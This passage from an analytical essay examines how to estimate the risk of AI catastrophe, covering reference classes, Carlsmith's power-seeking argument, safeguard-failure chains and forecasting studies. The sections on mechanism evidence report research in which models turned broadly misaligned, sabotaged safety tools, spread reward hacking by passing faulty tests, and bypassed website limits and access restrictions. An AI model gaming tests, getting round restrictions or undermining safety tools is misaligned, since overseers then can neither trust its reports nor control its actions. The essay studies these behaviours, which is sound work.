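Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the best possible reference class, but he thinks courts can manage without it because they only have to decide which party's proposed class is better. Franklin considers this method workable but prefers a simpler one. In his version, a feature is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, and the ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the case in question. We can identify relevant features by measuring correlations or using prior knowledge. Franklin would have experts or cross-examining lawyers scrutinise that knowledge, because people have persistent biases, such as overweighting very rare disasters like air crashes.

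Neither method works for an AI catastrophe. No past invention has caused human extinction, so a single rate of zero fits the whole record perfectly. Dividing inventions into narrower classes can't improve the fit, and Akaike's criterion will always favour the broadest class. It would put advanced AI in the same class as the zip fastener, because the record contains no extinctions to distinguish them. There are also no correlations with extinction to measure, which leaves only prior knowledge for judging which features are relevant. The class of things that share every relevant feature with an AI more capable than people may have no past members. When the ideal class is empty, Franklin advises using wider classes that share some of the features. If their rates conflict, as they do for Jones, he says that how to combine them is an unsolved problem.

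### Five classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff estimated the prior probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning superhuman AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would cause human extinction by 2070. He collected several classes that such a system might belong to and estimated how often something comparable to human extinction occurs in each. The prior ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined these estimates.

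| Class | What he counted | Range over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Animals that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions caused by inventions that might have seemed dangerous | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Faulty products | Recalled cars and meat, drugs with safety problems | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
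| Current AI systems | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, pandemics and others | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages for the first and last classes differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Freitas-Groff gave these two classes the most weight, with the highest weight on more capable species.

The species figures show how much a base rate can depend on the choice of reference class. About half of large animal species went extinct shortly after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if the class is humans. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. Across roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. There is some reason to use the wider classes, since more intelligence does not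 always bring control. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Somebody who thinks that only humans have the kind of intelligence that matters will still prefer the 50%.

Another difficulty is that humans took thousands of years to cause those extinctions. For the figures based on humans, Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would move no faster, which makes the risk in the first fifty years roughly zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI would do as much computing in those fifty years as humans had done in their history, and so could cause as many extinctions.

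For the known threats, he used only estimates with some basis in data or natural science. For example, astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid big enough to threaten mass extinction hits the Earth. The weighted average across all the threats is about one in a million per year, or 0.005% over fifty years. He thinks this is probably too low for AGI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, while a system that pursues goals might. It could also be too high, because scientists have studied these threats closely and have much less evidence about the danger from AGI.

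His overall average depends heavily on how he calculated it. The arithmetic mean of his fifty-year estimates is about 4%, but the geometric mean is about 0.03%. Suppose one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, half the higher figure, but the geometric mean is 0.1%, because it gives a tenfold difference between small probabilities the same weight as a tenfold difference between large ones. Neither is obviously the right way to combine classes that disagree this much.

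Extinction is also only one form of AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff separately used reference classes such as governments and corporations to estimate the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control, and got between 5% and 60%. This range can't be used to estimate the risk of permanent loss of human control, since people might willingly let AI manage resources for them, as citizens do with governments. He thinks the risk of a catastrophe that includes permanent disempowerment should lie between his figures for extinction and for control.

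### Counting threatening inventions

The class of threatening inventions is the closest to the one used in the track-record argument, but it leaves out inventions such as the wheel that nobody would have feared. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. None of them had ended humanity, but that doesn't justify a prior of zero.

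He used a standard method for this situation. It starts with a probability distribution over the unknown rate, called a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b). After k extinctions in n inventions, Bayes' rule gives another Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so the new mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Freitas-Groff set both a and b to 0.5, which statisticians call a Jeffreys prior. With no extinctions, k is 0, and the mean becomes

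0.5 / (n + 1).

If there have been 81 threatening inventions, the next one has a 0.5/82 chance of causing extinction, or 0.61%. If there have been seven, the chance is 0.5/8, or 6.25%. These figures are close to the two ends of his range. The higher end comes from a different way of estimating how many past inventions would have seemed dangerous. When he grouped related inventions into categories, he got 5%, which corresponds to nine categories.

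All three counts describe the same history. It is a matter of judgement whether gunpowder, the rifle and the machine gun are one threatening invention or three, and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to end humanity. A broader count, using the hundred major inventions in Astral Codex Ten's version of the track-record argument, would lower the answer further, to 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

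The choice of prior is just as important. A Jeffreys prior has a mean of 50%, so the calculation starts from the assumption that a threatening invention is as likely to end humanity as not. The table compares the Jeffreys prior with a uniform prior, which treats every rate between zero and one as equally likely, and with a more optimistic prior chosen for illustration.

| Prior | Mean before any inventions | After 7 harmless inventions | After 81 harmless inventions |
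|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.59% | 0.11% |

Counting the harmless inventions gives results from 0.11% to 11.1%, about a hundredfold difference, although none of the calculations includes an extinction. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because they start so high and leave out other evidence, such as how long humans have survived.

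He also worked out how high the rate could be without making the record very surprising. If each invention has a probability r of causing extinction, the probability of n harmless ones in a row is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 1% when

r = 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

For 81 inventions, r is 5.5%, and for nine categories it is 40%. If each new category of threatening invention had a 40% chance of ending humanity, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving all nine. A record this short makes very high rates unlikely, but it can't distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

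The method also assumes that all the inventions have the same unknown chance of causing disaster, so evidence about nuclear weapons is exactly as relevant to AI as evidence about any other dangerous invention. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous for a reason that applies to none of the others will not accept the calculation, however carefully the inventions were counted.

### A record that could only show survival

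Counting human extinctions has a further problem. If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so people will always find no human extinctions in their history, whether inventions are safe or deadly. This is an observation selection effect, meaning the evidence is filtered because somebody had to be there to observe it. The records of the 117 couriers were also filtered, since they left out everyone who got through.

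If civilisations on 1,000 planets each make ten threatening inventions, and each invention has a 50% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about one civilisation will survive all ten. If the chance is 0.1%, about 990 will. The survivors see ten harmless inventions in either case. If they can treat their own survival as evidence, it favours the lower risk by about 1,000 to one. But if they should take their survival for granted, because they could not have observed anything else, the likelihood ratio is 1 and they learn nothing about the risk. Philosophers disagree about which is correct. The Beta calculation treats survival as ordinary evidence, so anyone who takes survival for granted should reject it and keep their prior.

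The selection effect is easier to test for natural risks, because other species faced them too. Suppose humans have existed for 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in 500 million. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about 14%. The human record therefore seems to rule out the higher rate, unless selection has made it misleading. The Neanderthal record isn't filtered in this way, because people can observe that Neanderthals went extinct. Freitas-Groff reports estimates from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which put the annual risk at about 5 in a million based on Neanderthals, 0.6 in a million based on *Homo erectus*, and 1 in a million for a typical mammal. The estimate from the survival of modern humans is 2.5 in a million. Since it falls among the others, selection probably hasn't distorted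 it much. A 2019 paper on natural extinction risk by Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall also started from how long humans have survived.

That is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but Neanderthals never faced a threatening invention on the scale of AI. Freitas-Groff notes that nuclear weapons and other modern dangers are too recent for selection to have had a large effect. This helps a little, but it also means we have only a short record of them. Disasters that leave survivors are better evidence. If an invention had killed a tenth of humanity, the rest could have recorded it. His reference class of species also avoids this selection problem, because humans can count the large animals that died out.

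### Whether any class is close enough

In 2024, AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that extinction from AI has no usable reference class because it is "an event like no other". They add that a class is more useful the more closely the process behind its cases resembles the process behind the event being predicted. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Good reference classes are harder to find for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Philip Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as an example of a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

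Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is much further along this scale than a Greek exit. They reject animal extinctions, accidents with mass deaths, and transformations such as the industrial revolution as reference classes because they think none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which they see as the main uncertainties. They say past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative lessons, but not numbers that could justify a policy.

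They accept that asteroids are an exception, although no human has seen an impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can model how frequency falls as size increases and estimate how much energy a catastrophe would take. They can therefore use physics to extrapolate from the small impacts to a catastrophic one.

Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation for current AI systems, from incidents that killed a few people to one that kills 8 billion. He fitted several standard curves to the number of deaths per incident. Most of them made the annual probability of 8 billion deaths effectively zero, but the Pareto curve, which allows for rare but enormous events, put it between about 2 and 10 in 100,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data, and no theory of AI incidents gave a reason to choose one over another.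 He compared the exercise to forcing a square peg into a round hole. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because without a theory connecting small accidents to an enormous one, the answer depends on which curve is chosen.

Freitas-Groff had already replied in 2023 to a related objection, that people will just trade rival classes in a game of "reference-class tennis". He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates shows what range is reasonable. Comparing them also shows which class somebody has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. Most of his classes do not imply that extinction is more likely than not. But even his lowest overall figure, 1 in 10,000, is a hundred times the one-in-a-million benchmark for acceptable cancer risk that he cites from American regulation.

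This reply works against people who think the choice of class makes every number equally defensible. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who object that the classes are irrelevant, not only that they give different numbers. A range is informative only if at least some of the classes behind it resemble the case. Adding lottery wins and meteor showers would widen the range without teaching us anything about AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far if they mean that animal extinctions are no evidence at all. They are right that the fate of the mammoth is no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI, but it could be some guide to what happens once a much more capable agent exists, if capability is what allowed humans to displace other animals.

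### Class and mechanism

That "if" is a claim about mechanism, and each of the other classes depends on such a claim too. Threatening inventions are a good class if the danger comes from a powerful tool that people learn to manage, and faulty products are a good one if the main problem is ordinary defects that the manufacturer misses. Freitas-Groff relies on a mechanism when he says that the figure for known threats is too low because AGI could pursue goals. The panel in Shonubi's case also relied on one when it assumed that couriers learn with practice.

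Suppose a forecaster thinks that only two classes matter, and gives a weight w to more capable species and the rest to known extinction threats. Using Freitas-Groff's averages, the probability of extinction over fifty years is

w × 6.7% + (1 − w) × 0.005%.

If w is one half, the result is about 3.4%. If w is one tenth, it is 0.67%, still more than a hundred times the figure for known threats. A sceptic who wants an answer below 0.1% has to give the comparison with species a weight below about 1.5%, and it is reasonable to ask what justifies that confidence. Somebody who accepts the comparison completely gets only 6.7%, and needs further evidence to predict that extinction is likely. They might argue that humans are the only relevant species and that the other apes should be left out of the average, but that is again a claim about mechanism.

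Evidence about AI systems can change how much weight each reference class deserves. Tests showing that capable systems pursue their own goals and resist correction would make the comparison with a new species more apt, while evidence that they reliably do what their operators want would favor the comparison with earlier tools.

A forecaster who chooses a class in this way must avoid using the same evidence twice. Suppose the forecaster switches from known extinction threats to more capable species because of the tests, and the prior rises from 0.005% to 6.7%. If the forecaster then treats the same tests as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 59%. The tests have raised the estimate at both steps, though the calculation looks like a base rate combined with independent evidence about mechanism. The likelihood ratio should include only what the tests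 add after the forecaster has used them to choose the class.

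## Mechanism evidence for AI catastrophe

Forecasters choose a reference class based on their beliefs about mechanisms, so a base rate is only as reliable as those beliefs. Medicine has a long record of how reliable such beliefs are, because researchers can often compare what doctors expected from a mechanism with what happened to their patients.

### Statistics and mechanisms in medicine

*Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) argues that to establish that one thing causes another, scientists need both statistics showing that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present and evidence of a mechanism that links the two. This is known as the Russo-Williamson thesis.

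Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanisms each make up for a weakness in the other. Birth rates may be higher where there are more storks, but storks have no means of bringing babies, so something else must explain the correlation. Evidence of a mechanism is not enough on its own either, because the body contains many mechanisms and one may cancel or reverse the effect of another. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, add that the mechanisms together must be able to explain the size of the correlation.

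Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, argues that the thesis demands too much, because a well-controlled comparison can establish a cause without any known mechanism. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis compared groups of patients and found that antiseptic procedures reduced childbed fever. Doctors rejected his findings, arguably because germ theory did not yet exist to explain them, and many mothers and babies died who could have lived. Doctors also used aspirin for a century before anyone found out how it relieves pain.

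Howick also thinks a mechanism can sometimes be enough without a comparison. A large goitre can press on the airway and make breathing difficult. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through, so radiotherapy should help these patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and radiotherapy did help. Howick would rely on a mechanism only if people know every link between the treatment and the outcome and how each link behaves under treatment, and have allowed for links that work only some of the time.

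### The CAST trial

In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart attack survivors to prevent sudden death. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats. However, the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that nobody had verified that the drugs reduced the risk of sudden death.

Researchers tested the practice in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). They enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned each one to a drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That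 is 8.3% against 3.5%, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but it was a mistake to assume that suppressing a warning sign of death would prevent death. Howick cites an estimate that such drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. He thinks partial knowledge of a mechanism made the harm worse because it made the treatment look respectable, so more doctors used it.

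The Russo-Williamson thesis would not have supported these prescriptions, since nobody had yet compared death rates with and without the drugs. But even a mechanism and a comparison together can mislead if the comparison is poor. Researchers had a plausible account of how hormone replacement therapy could protect the heart, and women who took it had lower death rates than women who did not. But the women who did not take it were also more likely to die by homicide, which hormones can hardly explain, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. A randomised trial later suggested that the therapy made death from heart disease more likely, although some researchers think it does protect women in their fifties.

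A good trial can also mislead if people apply its results too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions.

Nobody can compare a group of worlds that built advanced AI with a group that did not, so under the Russo-Williamson thesis, nobody can currently establish that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. That does not make a catastrophe improbable, and policymakers often have to act before scientists have established a cause. But CAST is a reason to examine each link in an argument about AI separately, including the links that seem obvious.

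### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, loosely defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity, so it need not involve extinction.

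The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power over people and the world.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
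|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
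| 5. Such systems permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected developers to keep selecting systems that perform well in tests, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems aim at. But he also expected tests to reveal many problems, and developers to have good reasons not to release a system they had doubts about. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than disempowering everyone.

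Small changes in the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product from 5.1% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and accepts Carlsmith's other figures gets 9.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

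In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen from 5% in 2021 to more than 10%. He did not replace the six original figures, so readers cannot tell from the note which premises he had come to find more likely.

Other versions of the argument have different steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it is far beyond human control. Carlsmith relied much less on rapid self-improvement, so evidence that AI systems can improve themselves only slowly would weaken his argument less.

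### How long arguments mislead

Many sceptics distrust any forecast that depends on a series of speculative steps. Carlsmith discusses several reasons why multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give a result that is too high or too low.

People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Suppose an argument has 20 steps that each deserve a probability of 99%, but somebody gives each one only 90%. The product should be 82%, but this person will get 12%. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%, though he acknowledged that he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

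People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have turned out to be true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards a catastrophe has a probability of 80%, and if it is easy, each has a probability of 20%. Considered separately, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But the steps tend to happen together, and the true probability of all three is

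.5 × .8³ + .5 × .2³ = .256 + .004 = 26%.

The error can go the other way too. If AI systems had just done $1 trillion of damage, governments would be on their guard, and someone who forgets this will overestimate the probability of the fifth premise.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower limit on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith considered adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

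A short argument can make its conclusion look too likely by hiding how many things have to happen. "AI will become powerful and take over" sounds like two steps, but each could contain five. Carlsmith also felt that his whole account was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both points when he chose his probabilities. A forecaster who lowers Carlsmith's 5% estimate because dramatic predictions usually fail may therefore be repeating an adjustment that Carlsmith already tried to make.

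### Tendencies that training produces by accident

Carlsmith had to argue for most of his premises without observing the systems they described. Researchers can now test parts of his argument on much more capable systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as claims that evidence could support or undermine. It treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, so a finding that a system behaves badly does not by itself show that the system seeks power.

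In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment, in which the researchers took language models that already behaved acceptably and trained them further on code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

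The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither dataset had the same effect. These comparisons make the experiment convincing because they show that the harmful behaviour did not come from extra training alone, or even from insecure code alone.

Emergent misalignment supports part of Carlsmith's third premise, that training can give a system broad tendencies its developers did not choose. It does not show how often this happens when nobody has selected flawed training examples. A later experiment was closer to ordinary practice. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks it had used in developing its Claude models. The model began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do either.

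Sabotaging a safety tool is closer to the behaviour Carlsmith feared than giving a toxic answer is. But neither experiment shows that a model would pursue a goal of its own over a long period, gain power outside the laboratory or defeat people trying to stop it.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to write programs that would pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

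When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

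In another experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated was 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

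Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. In one experiment, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat.

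Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend on how systems behave once people are using them. Vaid's results support the claim that developers can miss such behaviour. A developer who tested the OpenAI model's agents individually would have found that 93% followed the rule, and might not have expected almost all of them to break it in a team.

The results are much weaker evidence of power-seeking, because cheating brought the agents no money, computing power or protection from being switched off. They are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

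The agents' reasons for cheating also matter. Vaid suggests that they may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, or that a teammate's code may have shown them a method that worked. The same cheat was much more persuasive with the label than without it, which suggests that perceived permission was at least part of the reason. If so, many of these agents misjudged what people would allow. Such misjudgments could still do serious damage, but Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power whether or not anyone would allow it.

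### Unintended actions on real websites

A critic can say that researchers designed these experiments to produce bad behaviour. Incidents that nobody planned are less open to that objection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
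- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

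These incidents support one step of the power-seeking argument, that a system may remove an obstacle to its task without permission. Reaching restricted data is a small example of gaining a resource in order to do something else. But Claude was not necessarily pursuing a goal of its own, and it did not try to keep the access permanently. The incidents also don't show how common this behaviour is, because that would require counting the times Claude met a restriction and respected it as well.

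Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than some cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic said that researchers had edited the record of one to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. The models never stopped working on their assigned exercises, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. They did not hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The incidents therefore show models using harmful means to do an assigned job, but don't establish whether a model would work against people to pursue an unintended goal.

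### Counting possible goals

Some people defend the third premise with a counting argument. An AI system could have any of an enormous number of goals, only a few of which its developers intend. Many of the others would also lead the system to behave well in training, perhaps because good behaviour would get it released. So a system that behaves well in training probably has a goal its developers did not intend.

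Critics object that counting possibilities proves nothing unless training selects goals at random. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then has to label 20 new pictures. There are just over a million (2^20) ways to label them, and only one is completely correct. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit the original pictures, the network would get about half of the new ones right. In practice, well-trained networks get nearly all of them right, so training must strongly favour some rules over others.

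The count also depends on how we divide up the goals. If there are 1,000 possible goals and the developers intend one, the probability of the intended goal is one in 1,000. If we count only two possibilities, "intended" and "unintended", the probability is one half. The number of threatening inventions was arbitrary in the same way.

The objection defeats the simple counting argument but not a weaker claim. If two goals would produce exactly the same behaviour in training, developers cannot tell from that behaviour which one the system has. They then need to know which kinds of goal their training method favours. Carlsmith based his 40% for the third premise on the difficulty of controlling a system's aims when developers can only select for its behaviour, so it does not require nearly all possible goals to be dangerous.

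Emergent misalignment provides some evidence about what training favours, because the models seem to have learned something general from narrow examples. That is alarming when the examples are bad, but it could help developers if models generalise as readily from good ones.

### What would have to go wrong

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine the later steps in more detail than Carlsmith did. They ask which safeguards would have to fail before a misaligned AI system could cause a permanent catastrophe. In one possible sequence,

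- developers fail to make the system behave as they intended;
- tests fail to reveal the danger, or fail to influence the decision to release it;
- limits on what the system can reach or do fail to contain it;
- companies and governments fail to prevent a dangerous use;
- people fail to stop the harm once it begins; and
- the survivors cannot preserve or rebuild what they need for a viable future.

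They accept that some catastrophes might not follow this order. A criminal, for instance, could cause one with a system that does exactly what he asks. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence, and that evidence of severe harm is not yet evidence of extinction. People live in many different places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain why none of them could survive or adapt. They do not estimate a probability.

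They separate the risk into two parts. Let C be a disaster on the scale of civilisation caused by AI, E a permanent outcome such as extinction or lasting disempowerment, and Q the probability of avoiding every such outcome after the disaster. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose an AI disaster has a probability of 10%, and humanity would avoid a permanent outcome 95% of the time if it happened. The probability of a permanent outcome through disaster is then 0.5%. A permanent outcome could also occur without any dramatic event, for example if people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. If such cases have a combined probability of 1%, they contribute twice as much to the total risk as the disaster does.

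Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating safeguards as independent. If six safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all six will fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 1% chance that a shared weakness disables all six, the probability of total failure is slightly more than 1%, about 10,000 times higher. A shared weakness could be a rushed release, or a wrong assumption that both the developers and the regulator rely on.

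### Whether anyone can test the argument

Another objection is that the power-seeking argument is untestable, because nobody can run an experiment that ends in human extinction. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers would live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, but that does not help anyone who has to decide sooner. Reaching 2070 safely also would not refute a 5% estimate of catastrophe by that year, since the estimate implies a 95% chance of a safe outcome.

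Sienicki and Sienicki reply that researchers can measure the intermediate steps. They can estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often an intervention then succeeds, and how often essential services recover after a disruption. If people detected the behaviour in time in 90% of trials and stopped it in 80% of those, they would prevent the harm in 72% of trials. Such figures apply only to the systems and conditions tested, so recovery from a local power failure is weak evidence about recovery from the collapse of civilisation.

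The objection is therefore strong against the last steps but weak against the early ones, where experiments could have turned out differently. Vaid's agents could have ignored their teammates' cheating, and the models that Betley and colleagues trained could have behaved badly only when writing code. Sienicki and Sienicki accept the related complaint that some stories about AI extinction are more detailed than the evidence justifies, but they think such stories are still useful for exploring possibilities if their assumptions are explicit.

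The later steps are hard to test, which helps explain why evidence about current systems has not ended the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. The two sides mainly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the technology's current state but not about how fast it would improve or whether people could recover from its failures. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample, and people may leave out their real reasons in an interview. But if the pattern is general, another example of a misbehaving model will change few minds unless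 it is evidence about one of the disputed causes.

### Observed behaviour and theoretical chains

People use "mechanism evidence" for both theoretical chains like Carlsmith's and observations like Vaid's. An observation can pass the sensitivity test, because the result might have been different if the claim about the system had been false. The result did differ for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule when other models broke it. A theoretical chain produces no such result, but it covers the whole route to a catastrophe, whereas each observation covers only a small part.

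Observations can therefore change the total only through the steps they concern. If the experiments and incidents persuaded someone to raise Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 60%, and the other figures stayed the same, the product would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. Even certainty about the third premise would raise it to only 12.8%. Most of the observations so far concern this premise or the beginning of the fourth, so more examples of the same kind will add less and less. Evidence about whether people could stop a system that had already done great damage is much scarcer and could matter more. Good evidence that people could stop such a system would greatly lower the estimate, however badly systems behaved in tests.

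The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows the danger of treating an early step as the outcome. Extra heartbeats were a warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Similarly, developers who train a system until it stops cheating in tests may have removed the cause of the cheating or only the sign of it. To find out which, they would have to observe the system in situations they had not used in training.

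## Forecasting studies of AI catastrophe

Nobody can directly test the last steps of the power-seeking argument, and published base rates vary greatly with the reference class. Some researchers have therefore asked skilled forecasters and subject experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from all the evidence. Their studies show how people weigh base rates against mechanism evidence when they have both.

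### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The experts included AI researchers, people trained in synthetic biology, and think-tank staff who study threats to humanity.

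Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, in teams that exchanged written arguments online. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about human extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would forecast. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This skill may not make them good judges of risk.

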